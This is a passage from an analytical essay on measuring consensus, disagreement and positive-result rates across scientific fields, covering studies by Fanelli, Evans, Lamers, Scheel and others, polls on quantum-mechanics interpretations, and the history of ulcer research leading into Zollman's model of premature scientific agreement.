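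In a statistical model that combined the measures, almost all of them helped to predict where a paper fell in the hierarchy. The number of references was related to the hierarchy in the opposite direction from the one expected, probably because it overlapped so much with the other measures. Price's index was among the weakest predictors, although other researchers had treated it as the standard measure of hardness.

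The sample of nearly 29,000 papers makes the averages very precise, but the hierarchy is less certain than the sample size might suggest. The prediction concerns the order of four groups, and a measure unrelated to consensus would produce that order by chance about once in 24 tries. Nine independent measures that all produced it would be overwhelming evidence, but these nine are far from independent. For example, longer papers tend to have more references and automatically have fewer title words per page.

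Fanelli and Glänzel also answer the objection that the differences are only customs. They point out that many disciplines envy physics, and argue that if research habits were arbitrary, most disciplines would have copied them from physics by now. This argument works fairly well against explanations based on style, since any sociologist can stop writing "I". It doesn't work against explanations based on money, because a sociologist needs funding to work with thirty co-authors.

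Clusters of shared references alone also can't show whether two groups are studying different problems or disagree about the same one. In the physical sciences, papers shared several references with a few other papers, while papers in the social sciences tended to share references with many others, more or less at random. Fanelli and Glänzel interpret the tight clusters as groups working on well-defined problems, but competing schools that ignore each other's work would also produce tight clusters.

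### Agreement as a concentrated vocabulary

Evans and colleagues measured agreement from the words in articles. They reasoned that researchers who share theories and methods will keep using the same terms, while competing schools will each use their own. They took a random 5 percent of the articles published in eight disciplines between 1991 and 2011, and sorted the titles and abstracts of these 167,959 articles into seven three-year periods.

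Their measure of consensus uses Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a text spreads its use over different words. If a text contains V different words, and p₁ is the share of the text that consists of the first word, p₂ the second and so on, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_V log p_V).

Entropy is highest, at log V, when all the words are equally common. Evans and colleagues therefore define

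consensus = 1 − H / log V.

For example, a discipline might have only four words, which its members use 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent of the time. With natural logarithms, H is then 0.94 and log 4 is 1.39, so the discipline scores 1 − 0.94/1.39, or 0.32. If its members used all four words equally often, H would equal log 4 and the score would be 0.

They also compared each three-year period with the next. To measure turnover at the edge of a discipline, they counted the different words in each period, ignoring how often authors used them:

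turnover = 1 − (number of words in both periods) / √(n₁n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of different words in the two periods. They took high turnover as a sign of rapid discovery, because researchers in such a field try many new ideas and drop most of them. To measure stability at the centre they used the frequencies as well:

stability = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + …) / √[(f₁² + f₂² + …)(g₁² + g₂² + …)],

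where f₁ is how often the first word appears in the earlier period, g₁ is how often it appears in the later one, and so on.

Suppose a new word replaces one of the three rarer words in the example and also makes up 10 percent of the text. Turnover is 0.25 because one of the four words has changed, but stability is 0.98 because the main word is as common as before. If instead all four words remain, but the most common word falls to 10 percent and one of the others rises to 70 percent, turnover is 0 and stability is 0.31. The consensus score is 0.32 in both periods because the text is just as concentrated, though on a different word. Evans and colleagues suggest that high consensus combined with low stability might mark a change of paradigm.

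On average, the natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on all three measures. Economists and psychologists had more concentrated vocabularies than sociologists and political scientists. The ranking for stability, from highest to lowest, was physics, chemistry, mathematics, economics, biology, psychology, sociology and political science. Economics ranked surprisingly high, which Evans and colleagues attribute to its growing use of mathematical models.

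Turnover didn't follow the usual ranking of disciplines by hardness. Chemistry had the most, and biology also had more than physics. Sociology and political science had more than economics and psychology. Evans and colleagues concluded that a discipline's reputation for hardness may depend less on rapid discovery than on consensus and stability. Naming may also explain the high turnover in chemistry and biology. Chemists constantly name new compounds, and biologists name new genes and species, which adds new words to the literature even when the discoveries are routine.

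The three measures had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.73. Alpha is a reliability statistic that shows how closely several measures vary together, and researchers often treat 0.7 as the lowest acceptable value. Evans and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of a single underlying property, which they call paradigmaticness. But alpha can only show that the measures have something in common, not that what they share is agreement.

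The size of the samples could be part of what they have in common. A larger sample contains more rare words, which raise log V a lot but H only a little. In the example with four words, suppose a larger sample contains four more words that each make up 1 percent of the text, while the original four keep their proportions. The score rises from 0.32 to 0.46, even though no one's views have changed.

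Over the whole period, the real samples ranged from about 237,000 words for political science to about 5.1 million for physics. From largest to smallest, the order was physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics, economics, psychology, sociology and political science, which is close to the usual order from hard to soft. Evans and colleagues found similar results when they defined the disciplines more broadly, which would have changed the sample sizes, so size probably isn't the whole explanation. Taking the same number of words from each discipline would be an easy way to check.

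Words can also have different meanings in different fields, as "culture" does in biology and sociology. Evans and colleagues repeated the analysis with pairs of words, which are less ambiguous, and the results correlated with the originals at 0.94 or higher. This deals with ambiguity quite well, but it doesn't address disagreement between people who use the same vocabulary, such as economists who argue about market efficiency.

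The two studies can't easily confirm each other. Fanelli and Glänzel assumed that their measures reflected consensus and used them to test the hierarchy, while Evans and colleagues used the hierarchy to judge whether their measures worked. If something other than consensus, such as money or the size of a literature, also declines from physics to sociology, both studies could have produced these results without measuring agreement.

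### Sentences that express disagreement

A more direct approach is to look for authors who say they disagree. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman had already followed particular disputes through citation networks. In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (2021), Lamers, Boyack and colleagues searched for disagreement in about four million papers published by Elsevier, the largest scientific publisher, between 2000 and 2015.

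They examined only sentences that cite other work. They counted a sentence as disagreement if its author contradicted an earlier paper or reported a controversy among other researchers. To find such sentences, they chose 13 groups of cue phrases, such as "controversial", "no consensus" and "contrary". They searched for each group alone and then near each of four sets of words, for studies, ideas, methods and results, which made 65 searches.

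To check the searches, two members of the team read about 50 sentences from each one and judged whether each sentence expressed scientific disagreement. They gave the same verdict 85.5 percent of the time. Sentences found with "no consensus" almost always expressed disagreement, but only 20 percent of those found with "contrast" alone did. The team kept the 23 searches in which at least 80 percent of the sentences expressed disagreement.

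These searches matched 0.31 percent of all citing sentences. The rate was 0.61 percent in the social sciences and humanities, 0.41 percent in biomedicine and health, 0.29 percent in the life and earth sciences, 0.15 percent in the physical sciences and engineering, and 0.06 percent in mathematics and computer science. Lamers and colleagues warn that the differences between fields are more informative than the rates themselves, because they deliberately left out phrases that would have found more disagreement but also more false matches. An earlier study classified about 2 percent of references in an immunology journal as negative.

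Two checks suggest that the method detects real disagreement. Authors expressed disagreement 2.4 times as often when they cited other people as when they cited themselves. Many of the papers that attracted the most disagreement were part of a long dispute over the formation of the North China Craton, an ancient block of the earth's crust.

The order of the five broad fields fits the hierarchy of the sciences, but that hierarchy doesn't hold among the 817 smaller fields the team compared. In *A first step in quantifying disagreement across science*, a summary for the blog Leiden Madtrics, the team likens palaeontologists to sociologists in how much they disagree. Palaeontologists can't rerun the events they study, so they have to argue from an incomplete record. Disagreement was also relatively high in research on health policy and transport, where scientists use technical methods to study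 people. These exceptions fit the idea that disputes last when experiments are difficult, whatever the field.

A low rate can hide a lot of disagreement. Authors may dispute a claim without citing it or in technical language that the searches miss. They may argue at conferences or on social media and leave the argument out of their papers. They may also ignore work they think is bad, and the searches would find no disagreement between two schools that never cite each other. The rate can also overstate disagreement. Many scholars in the humanities expect an author to present her argument as an attack on somebody else's, so their papers may exaggerate how much they disagree. In political science the searches sometimes picked up the word "debate" in papers about debates.

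Computer science shows that a low disagreement rate can be misleading. Together with mathematics, it had the lowest rate, yet the two NeurIPS committees of 2014 disagreed on about a quarter of the papers they both judged. A machine-learning researcher who thinks little of a rival method usually reports that her own method scores higher on a standard test, rather than calling the rival method controversial. None of the 23 searches would find such a report.

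Disagreement rates also fell by 35 percent in the physical sciences and engineering between 2000 and 2015. This might mean that physicists and engineers were settling their disputes. Lamers and colleagues also mention the growth of research teams, whose members have to agree with each other before they publish. In that case, researchers may have been disagreeing in team discussions instead of in papers.

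### Measuring a small field that publishes on forums

AI alignment researchers publish conference papers and preprints, but also long posts on websites such as the Alignment Forum, where others comment. Their literature is small and growing quickly, which rules out several of the measures, at least in their usual form.

Price's index would be very high for alignment whether or not its researchers agreed. The formula given earlier could in principle subtract the effect of growth, but it requires a reliable count of publications for each year. That count would depend on somewhat arbitrary decisions, because the same work may appear as a forum post, then as a preprint and then as a conference paper. Page length and graph area mean little for forum posts, which have no pages. Forum authors write "I" by convention. The number of authors would mostly separate people at large AI companies from people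 working alone.

The vocabulary measures are more promising. Evans and colleagues say they could easily apply them to conference proceedings or text from the internet, although they didn't test this. The size problem would be serious, because the alignment literature is tiny compared with that of physics. A fair comparison would take equal amounts of text from alignment and from another young area of machine learning. It would also compare posts with posts and abstracts with abstracts, since a 5,000-word post will have a wider vocabulary than a 200-word abstract.

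Shared references would probably be more useful if researchers counted links in forum posts as references. But authors in a small field share references partly because they have little to choose from. If each paper cites 20 works at random from a literature of 200, any two papers will share two references on average, compared with 0.02 for a literature of 20,000. The useful measure is therefore how far sharing exceeds what random choice would produce. Someone would then have to read the papers in each cluster with shared references to find out whether the clusters address different problems or give rival answers to the same one.

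Cue phrases may detect disagreement better on forums than in journals, because commenters often say plainly what they think is wrong and the replies remain public, whereas journal referees usually do this in confidential reports. The phrases that Lamers and colleagues chose would miss much of the disagreement on forums, so researchers would need a new list, or could have a language model classify the comments and check a sample by hand. They should record whether each comment disputes a claim, a method or the importance of a problem. They would also need to compare the results with those from forums in other technical fields, because the same researcher may write "in contrast to earlier findings" in a conference paper and "I think this is just wrong" in a comment.

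## Positive-result rates across disciplines

The positive-result rate is harder to dismiss as a discipline's custom than referees' verdicts, reference lists or vocabulary, because it reflects what papers report finding rather than how scientists judge research and write about it. Fanelli accepted that a field might owe its high rate to a tradition of not publishing negative results. But he pointed out that such a tradition, unlike one of writing "I" in abstracts, makes the field's literature less reliable.

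He expected softer fields to have higher rates of positive results because their researchers have more choices to make. Suppose a psychologist wants to test whether lonely people spend more money. She could measure loneliness with a questionnaire or by counting visitors, measure spending over a week or a year, and include or exclude a participant who spent far more than the others. She can defend any of these choices, and if one combination shows nothing, she may sincerely decide that another was better. If loneliness has no effect on spending and she tries ten independent analyses, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, she has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one. An astronomer who predicts the date of a comet's return has far fewer ways to make a wrong prediction look right.

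### Fanelli's count of 2,434 papers

To compare disciplines, Fanelli searched 10,837 journals for papers published between 2000 and 2007 that contained "test* the hypothes*", where each asterisk stands for any ending. He took at most 150 papers from nearly every discipline. For each paper, he checked whether the authors had concluded that the evidence supported their hypothesis. If a paper tested several hypotheses, he used only the first to appear.

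Of the 2,434 papers from 20 disciplines, 2,045 (84 percent) reported a positive result. The rate was lowest in space science, at 70.2 percent, and highest in psychology and psychiatry, at 91.5 percent. Fanelli compared disciplines by their odds, meaning the number of positive papers for every negative one. The raw odds were about 2.4 in space science and 10.8 in psychology and psychiatry. The table gives the odds in some disciplines as a multiple of those in space science, after Fanelli's correction for papers that tested several hypotheses.

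| Discipline | Odds relative to space science | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Geosciences | 1.2 | 0.7–2.2 |
| Computer science | 2.0 | 0.9–4.4 |
| Physics | 2.4 | 1.1–5.1 |
| Chemistry | 2.5 | 1.2–5.0 |
| Social sciences, general | 2.7 | 1.5–5.1 |
| Clinical medicine | 3.6 | 1.8–7.3 |
| Materials science | 4.0 | 1.9–8.8 |
| Psychology and psychiatry | 4.9 | 2.4–10.2 |
| Economics and business | 5.1 | 2.4–10.8 |

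The odds of a positive result in psychology and economics look so high partly because they are compared with the odds in the lowest-scoring discipline. They are only about twice as high as in physics. Physics, chemistry and general social science have nearly equal odds, and materials science is closer to psychology than to physics.

The hierarchy of the sciences is clearer when Fanelli groups the disciplines. After corrections, the odds of a positive result were 2.3 times as high in the social sciences as in the physical sciences, and 1.3 times as high in the biological sciences as in the physical sciences. Studies of human behaviour had 3.4 times the odds of physical and chemical studies of non-biological material. The rates themselves differ less than the odds. For papers in pure disciplines that test one hypothesis, Fanelli's model implies positive-result rates of about 79 percent in the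 physical sciences, 83 percent in the biological sciences and 89 percent in the social sciences. Reliably telling a field at 79 percent from one at 89 percent would take about 200 papers from each, and a small field may not have that many papers that test a hypothesis.

Positive-result rates in applied disciplines, such as engineering and clinical medicine, were high throughout and showed no trend from the physical to the social sciences. The odds of a positive result in the applied social sciences were only 1.1 times those in the applied physical sciences. The confidence interval ran from about 0.6 to 2.2, so Fanelli could have missed a moderate difference. He suggested that applied researchers more often test whether two things are related than why, and that such hypotheses are more likely to be true. For example, an engineer who tests whether a coating slows rust has usually seen it do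 so already. If this explains the high rates, a high rate in an applied field is weak evidence of how soft the field is.

A paper's discipline also explains very little about its result. Fanelli's models had a Nagelkerke's R² between 0.03 and 0.05, on a scale where 0 means a model doesn't help to predict the outcome and 1 means it predicts it perfectly. Since at least 70 percent of papers were positive in every discipline, the best guess about any single paper, whatever its discipline, is that it is positive. A small difference between averages can still be real, and Fanelli noted that ecological studies typically explain about as little. But most of what determines a paper's result lies outside the broad categories he compared.

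The search phrase may be a bigger problem. Fanelli (2011) reports in *A proxy for studying positive-outcome bias without meta-analysis* that it appeared in 14,181 clinical medicine abstracts between 1990 and 1999, but in only 92 in physics, 79 in space science and 38 in computer science. Physicists published far more than 92 papers in that decade. Most of them presumably measured or calculated something without announcing a hypothesis, so those who used the phrase may be unusual. Fanelli admitted that astronomers might say they "tested a hypothesis" mainly when it failed, and sociologists mainly when it succeeded. He thought this would show that physical scientists try harder to refute their ideas, but it could equally be a difference in how they write.

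Fanelli also classified the papers himself, knowing which discipline each came from. An assistant with basic written instructions agreed with him on 18 of 20 papers. That agreement is reassuring, but 20 papers is a very small sample when the groups differ by only 5 to 10 points.

### Three ways to reach 79 percent

Even a perfect count would leave the cause of a high rate open. A simple model shows why. Suppose that a share t of a field's hypotheses are true. Researchers find an effect with probability w when the hypothesis is true (this is the power of their tests) and with probability a when it is false. The share of tests that come out positive is then

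T = tw + (1 − t)a.

Publication bias changes the rate that readers see. If a negative result is only f times as likely to be published as a positive one, the share of published results that are positive is

P = T / [T + f(1 − T)].

If half of a field's hypotheses are true, the power is 0.8 and the false-positive rate is 0.05, the share of tests with positive results, T, is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 42.5 percent. If negative results are a fifth as likely to be published as positive ones, the share of published results that are positive, P, is 0.425 / (0.425 + 0.2 × 0.575), or 79 percent. With the same power and false-positive rate, a field that published everything would need about 98 percent of its hypotheses to be true to reach that figure. Researchers could also reach it by adjusting their analyses until they got a positive result. The table compares three invented fields.

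| | Journals filter results | Predictions are safe | Analysis is flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses that are true | 50% | 98% | 50% |
| True hypotheses that test positive | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| False hypotheses that test positive | 5% | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of publishing a negative result, relative to a positive one | 1/5 | Equal | Equal |
| Published results that are positive | 79% | 79% | 79% |
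| Published positive results that are false | 6% | 0.1% | 38% |

Counting positive results alone would not distinguish these fields. The field with safe predictions may be very mature, with a theory good enough that its predictions nearly always succeed, or its researchers may just be unadventurous. The other two fields test hypotheses that are right only half the time.

When journals filter out negative results, the positive ones don't change, so 94 percent of the published positives are still correct. This filtering does more harm when several teams test the same hypothesis, because readers see the positive results without the negative ones. Flexible analysis reduces the reliability of individual papers much more than filtering does, because it makes negative results look positive.

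The model is more useful if we know the power of a field's tests. Without publication bias or flexible analysis, the positive-result rate can't be higher than the power, even if every hypothesis is true. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* applies this reasoning to studies of whether people are more likely to believe statements they have heard before. Of 129 studies that reported the relevant statistics, 124 (96 percent) found the effect. If the effect was real in all of them, their average power must have been about 96 percent. Estimates of average power for psychology as a whole are below 50 percent and perhaps as low as 35. Unless those estimates are badly wrong, accurate theories alone can't explain positive-result rates above 90 percent in psychology.

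Publication bias is easiest to measure when someone has a list of every study. For antidepressants, *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98 percent of positive trials were published but only 48 percent of negative ones. If 42.5 percent of a field's tests were positive and its results were published at those rates, about 60 percent of its published results would be positive. In fields where the published rate is above 80 percent, either publication bias is much stronger or something else raises the rate.

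Maturity could also lower the rate of positive results, even though better theories make more accurate predictions. Fanelli mentions a suggestion that maturing sciences move from studying easily observed relationships to studying the hidden mechanisms behind them. Hypotheses about mechanisms are riskier and should fail more often.

### Whether negative results are disappearing

In *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (2011), Fanelli extended his sample to more than 4,600 papers published between 1990 and 2007. The positive-result rate rose from about 70 percent to about 86 percent over that period, and it rose faster in the social sciences and some biomedical fields. If the rate measured a discipline's softness, it should have changed more slowly, because a discipline doesn't lose its theories and methods in a few years. Fanelli concluded that research was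 becoming less pioneering, less objective or both.

The increase could occur without any change in how scientists do research. If 42.5 percent of tests were positive throughout, as in the model, the positive share of published results would rise from 70 to 86 percent if negative results went from being about a third as likely to be published as positive ones to about an eighth as likely.

De Winter and Dodou (2015), in *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, challenged both the trend and the hierarchy. Using data from Fanelli's graphs, they found very similar average rates of positive results: 78.3 percent in the physical sciences, 80.1 percent in the biological sciences and 81.5 percent in the social sciences. The rates rose by 0.65, 0.92 and 1.44 percentage points a year respectively, but the confidence intervals of these slopes overlapped.

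Overlapping intervals are weak grounds for doubting a difference. The slope for the social sciences is 0.79 points a year steeper than for the physical sciences, and the intervals de Winter and Dodou report imply a margin of error of about 0.65 on that difference, so the slopes probably did differ. The similar averages are a better objection to Fanelli's hierarchy, but they combine pure and applied disciplines, and Fanelli had found the hierarchy only in the pure ones.

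De Winter and Dodou then searched the abstracts of about 30 million papers from 1990 to 2013 for signs of positive and negative results, including p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The share of abstracts with a p-value from 0.041 to 0.049 grew 10.3-fold, while the share with one from 0.051 to 0.059 grew 3.6-fold. The ratio of just-significant to just-insignificant results rose from 1.6 to 4.7.

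In other searches, the ratio of abstracts with "significant difference" to those with "no significant difference" rose only from 0.60 to 0.85, and the ratio of "p < 0.05" to "p > 0.05" fell from 19.7 to 5.6. De Winter and Dodou concluded that the trend depends heavily on the search term, and they found no support for the hierarchy.

Fanelli had already replied to a preprint of their paper in *Response to de Winter and Dodou (2014)*. He pointed out that he had claimed only that the percentage of negative results was falling, which can happen even while their number grows. He objected that de Winter and Dodou had put some papers in several disciplines at once and had fitted straight lines to percentages, which is the wrong method for outcomes that are either positive or negative. He also argued that in their own data, positive results had grown fastest in the social sciences, as he had predicted.

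Fanelli was right about percentages, but his claim about the social sciences holds less well in De Winter and Dodou's published paper, where the ratio of "p < 0.05" to "p > 0.05" fell faster in the social sciences than in the physical sciences. De Winter and Dodou got similar, though noisier, results when they repeated the analysis with papers that belonged to only one discipline.

Neither side's data show whether the hierarchy exists, partly because the searches don't directly measure support for hypotheses. A doctor who reports "no significant difference" between a cheap drug and an expensive one may have hoped for that result. Physicists rarely use p-values. P-values just below 0.05 were 65.7 times as common in the biological sciences as in the physical sciences, and 84 percent of the physical-science papers that contained them were also classified as biology.

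Even if Fanelli was right about everything else, the trend he found would weaken the case for using the positive-result rate as a sign of maturity. The rate rose by 16 points between 1990 and 2007, about five times the gap between the average physical and social science over that period and more than the 10-point gap that his earlier model implies for pure disciplines. If a higher rate meant less maturity, science as a whole would have become much less mature in those years, which is hard to believe. De Winter and Dodou suggest that scientists may have learned to make more accurate predictions, in which case a rising rate would be a sign of progress.

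### Registered reports

A registered report gives researchers less opportunity to hide or alter a negative result. Before anyone knows the result, the researchers send a journal their question and method, referees review these, and the journal agrees to publish the paper. Two journals proposed the modern format in 2012, and more than 300 had adopted it within about a decade.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. They found positive results for the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports.

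The odds of a positive result were about 30 times as high in the ordinary papers. Assuming both groups tested equally plausible hypotheses with equal power, publication bias alone could explain this only if positive results were about 30 times as likely to be published as negative ones. That bias would be far stronger than the one in antidepressant trials. Flexible analysis probably accounts for some of the difference.

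The hypotheses may also have been different. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies, and researchers are more likely to repeat a study if they doubt its result. Psychologists might also choose the format for risky ideas, since they can publish even if the idea fails. But journals usually expect registered reports to have high statistical power, which should make positive results more common if the hypotheses are true.

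Poor research is a less likely explanation. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no less novel, although some of the researchers may have known and liked the format.

Two other comparisons found smaller differences in the same direction. They included preregistered studies, whose authors record their plans in advance but don't necessarily have a journal's promise to publish. According to *Preregistration in practice*, one comparison found positive results in 64 percent of preregistered papers and 79 percent of others, while the other found 48 and 66 percent. The three estimates for ordinary psychology papers are therefore 96, 79 and 66 percent. This 30-point range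 within one discipline is larger than the 21-point gap between psychology and space science in Fanelli's survey.

Registered reports are probably the best evidence against reading the positive-result rate as a measure of maturity. Psychologists who use them have a rate of 44 percent, much lower than that of astronomers in Fanelli's sample. They have the same theories and training as their colleagues, and mostly the same instruments, so only the publication rules have clearly changed. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* argues that even if every finding in psychology were replicable, the field might still be piling up separate results instead of building cumulative knowledge.

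A journal of parapsychology, the study of telepathy and similar claims, began using an early version of the format in the 1970s. According to *Registered reports*, an analysis of 60 of the journal's papers, 28.4 percent of the statistical tests in ordinary papers were significant, compared with 8.4 percent (11 of 131) in registered ones. If every hypothesis in the registered papers were false, about 6 or 7 tests would still be significant by chance. These are rates for tests, while Fanelli's are for papers, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the low rate in registered papers is what we would expect if honest researchers tested hypotheses that were nearly all false, and few scientists would call parapsychology mature.

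### Counts in machine learning

Fanelli estimated that the odds of a positive result were twice as high in computer science as in space science, but the confidence interval included no difference. He also had few computer science papers to choose from. The *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) gives a likely reason for the shortage: machine-learning researchers seldom form a hypothesis before they run their experiments, and nobody expects them to. They more often build a system and report how well it performs.

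One can still count positive results by treating "the new method is better" as the hypothesis. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) criticizes the common view that a result is good only if the proposed method beats the best existing one. A high rate of positive results is then unsurprising, because researchers can keep changing a method until it beats the existing ones. This is normal in engineering, where someone who tries 50 designs and publishes the one that works has made something useful, though reporting the 49 failures might have saved colleagues some time.

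However, the comparison with older methods can mislead. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid motion. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 94.8 percent mentioned only positive ones, 5.2 percent mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones. Counting partial support as positive, as Fanelli did, would raise the rate to 100 percent.

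They also reviewed 82 articles that compared machine learning with standard numerical methods. Of these, 93 percent claimed that machine learning was better, but 79 percent of those claims relied on a weak baseline, such as a slow or outdated version of the standard method. A weak baseline can make machine learning look better even when every number is reported accurately. About 16 of the 82 articles claimed that machine learning was better than a strong baseline.

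Nobody seems to have counted positive results across machine learning as a whole. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) presents the fluid studies as a measurement of the pattern in one subfield. For the scale of publication bias elsewhere, it cites Fanelli's data, which end in 2007, and those of Scheel and colleagues, which end in 2018. A new count in machine learning would probably find a positive rate close to 100 percent, which would be hard to learn much from. Measuring the share of claims that survive a comparison with the best available alternative would take longer, because someone has to run or at least check the comparisons, but it would distinguish a field that is improving its methods from one that keeps comparing them with weak alternatives.

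## Consensus without knowledge, and knowledge without consensus

Agreement among researchers is as ambiguous as a high positive-result rate. Scientists may agree because they know something, or because they have all made the same mistake. They can also know a great deal about a subject and still disagree, as physicists do about quantum mechanics.

### What physicists agree on in quantum mechanics

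Quantum mechanics has been the standard theory of atoms and light for about a century, and students everywhere learn to solve much the same problems with it. They describe a system's state with a mathematical expression called the wavefunction, which changes smoothly over time according to an equation Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926. To predict a measurement, they calculate a number called an amplitude for each possible result and square its size to get the probability. If an electron's spin has an amplitude of 0.8 for "up" and 0.6 for "down", they should expect "up" in 64 percent of measurements and "down" in 36 percent.

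Physicists agree about the 64 percent but not about what the electron was doing before anyone measured it. On the Copenhagen interpretation, which goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, it had no definite spin until the measurement. On the many-worlds interpretation, both results occur, each in its own branch of the universe. On the de Broglie–Bohm theory, the electron always has a definite position and is guided by a wave, so its starting position determines the result. On epistemic interpretations, the wavefunction only describes what somebody knows or believes. All of these give the same 64 percent. A few physicists have proposed changing Schrödinger's equation so that the wavefunction collapses to one result by itself, and experiments could in principle refute those proposals.

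For the centenary of quantum mechanics, the journal *Nature* sent a survey to over 15,000 researchers who had recently published on the subject, and to people at an anniversary meeting. *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports 1,101 responses, a response rate of at most about 7 percent. The Copenhagen interpretation was the favourite of 36 percent of respondents, followed by epistemic approaches with 17 percent, many worlds with 15 percent and the de Broglie–Bohm theory with 7 percent. Only 24 percent thought their favourite was correct. The others considered it adequate, or merely the best they knew of.

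They disagreed just as much about details. Forty-five percent said there is a boundary between quantum and classical objects, and 45 percent said there is not. Forty-seven percent said the wavefunction is only a tool for prediction, while 36 percent thought it represents reality at least partly.

Earlier polls had found similar disagreement among specialists. *A Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics* (Schlosshauer, Kofler and Zeilinger, 2013) reports a 16-question poll of 33 participants at a 2011 conference in Austria. Forty-two percent favored the Copenhagen interpretation, 24 percent favored interpretations based on information and 18 percent favored many worlds, while nobody chose de Broglie–Bohm. Fifty-eight percent thought that personal philosophical prejudice played a large part in the choice of interpretation.

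Norsen and Nelson (2013, *Yet Another Snapshot of Foundational Attitudes Toward Quantum Mechanics*) then gave the same questionnaire to 76 people at a conference in Germany, and 63 percent chose de Broglie–Bohm. Several organisers were prominent supporters of that theory, and Norsen and Nelson concluded that such polls mostly reflect whom the organisers invited. Sivasundaram and Nielsen (2016, *Surveying the Attitudes of Physicists Concerning Foundational Issues of Quantum Mechanics*) tried to reach ordinary physicists by e-mailing 1,234 of them at eight universities. They received 149 usable replies, about 44 percent of them from Danes. The table compares these polls with an informal vote that the physicist Max Tegmark held at a 1997 workshop, using the counts in Sienicki and Sienicki (2025, *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics*).

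| Poll | Respondents | Copenhagen | de Broglie–Bohm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark's workshop, 1997 | 48 | 27% | 8% |
| Schlosshauer and colleagues, 2011 | 33 | 42% | 0% |
| Norsen and Nelson, 2013 | 76 | 4% | 63% |
| Sivasundaram and Nielsen, 2016 | 149 | 39% | 2% |
| *Nature*, 2025 | 1,101 | 36% | 7% |

Copenhagen came first among the named interpretations every time except at the German conference, but it never had a majority. Many of its supporters may also have chosen it by default. In the 2016 survey, 36 percent had no favourite, and most respondents were unfamiliar with the measurement problem, the question of how a measurement turns a range of possibilities into one definite result. In *Nature*'s survey, almost half of the experimenters chose Copenhagen, compared with 20 percent of people who had done research in philosophy or the foundations of quantum physics.

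These physicists can do their work without agreeing on the answer. Sienicki and Sienicki, drawing on Kuhn, suggest that normal science can continue without an agreed account of what exists, as long as researchers can keep solving new problems by modelling them on old ones. Agreement on how to calculate and test is therefore separate from agreement on interpretation, and physics mostly relies on the first. The surveys alone would make the field look like an immature collection of quarrelling schools, even though its members have used the same theory to build lasers and computer chips.

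The boundary between calculation and interpretation is less clear than this suggests. In the 1960s John Bell proved that any theory meeting certain conditions limits how strongly measurements on two distant particles can be correlated. Experiments have exceeded the limit, so at least one of the conditions must be false. In the Austrian poll, 52 percent thought this showed that measurements nobody performs have no results. At the German conference 3 percent agreed, while 74 percent thought it showed some form of nonlocality (roughly, that distant events can depend on each other directly). Norsen and Nelson found this the most surprising difference between the polls, because the question comes close to asking what a mathematical theorem assumes.

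Interpretation may also become more important. Three-quarters of *Nature*'s respondents expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics, which can't describe gravity. Physicists looking for that theory might get different ideas from different interpretations, even though the interpretations make the same predictions now.

Elsewhere in physics, people sometimes claim more agreement than exists. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 1,675 people to an open online questionnaire from *Physics Magazine*. Only 54 percent of respondents thought that black holes preserve information about what falls into them, though commentators sometimes describe physicists as broadly agreed on this. More than two-thirds chose the same answer on only one question, which asked what "the Big Bang" means. The survey was about controversial topics, so it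 mainly describes the research frontier and doesn't suggest that physicists are unsure of the core.

### How researchers can all drop the better method

Mid-twentieth-century doctors agreed much more about stomach ulcers than physicists do about the wavefunction, and they were wrong. Bacteria and excess acid had both been proposed as causes around 1875. Several researchers saw bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals, and a few doctors reported curing ulcers with antibiotics. But in 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients. He found no bacteria living in the stomach and concluded that the earlier sightings were contamination.

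Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Few people looked again for more than 20 years. The Greek authorities eventually fined John Lykoudis, a doctor who had been treating ulcer patients with antibiotics since 1958. In 1979 Robin Warren used a different stain and saw the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a solution of it, became ill and cured himself with antibiotics. Warren and Marshall won the Nobel prize in 2005 for showing that it is the main cause of ulcers.

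The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this episode in 2010 to introduce a model of how sensible scientists can agree too soon. They have two methods to choose from, one slightly better than the other. The model then runs as follows:

1. Each scientist starts with a random opinion about how well the methods work.
2. She uses the method she thinks is better 1,000 times and counts the successes.
3. She updates her opinion using her own results and those of the scientists she is in contact with.
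4. Everyone repeats steps 2 and 3, for 10,000 rounds in all.

The update follows Bayes's rule. If a scientist sees s successes in n trials, her new estimate of the method's success rate is

(α + s) / (α + β + n),

where α and β represent her earlier opinion and start somewhere between 0 and 4. Her starting opinion therefore counts for no more than eight trials, and the first batch of results will swamp it.

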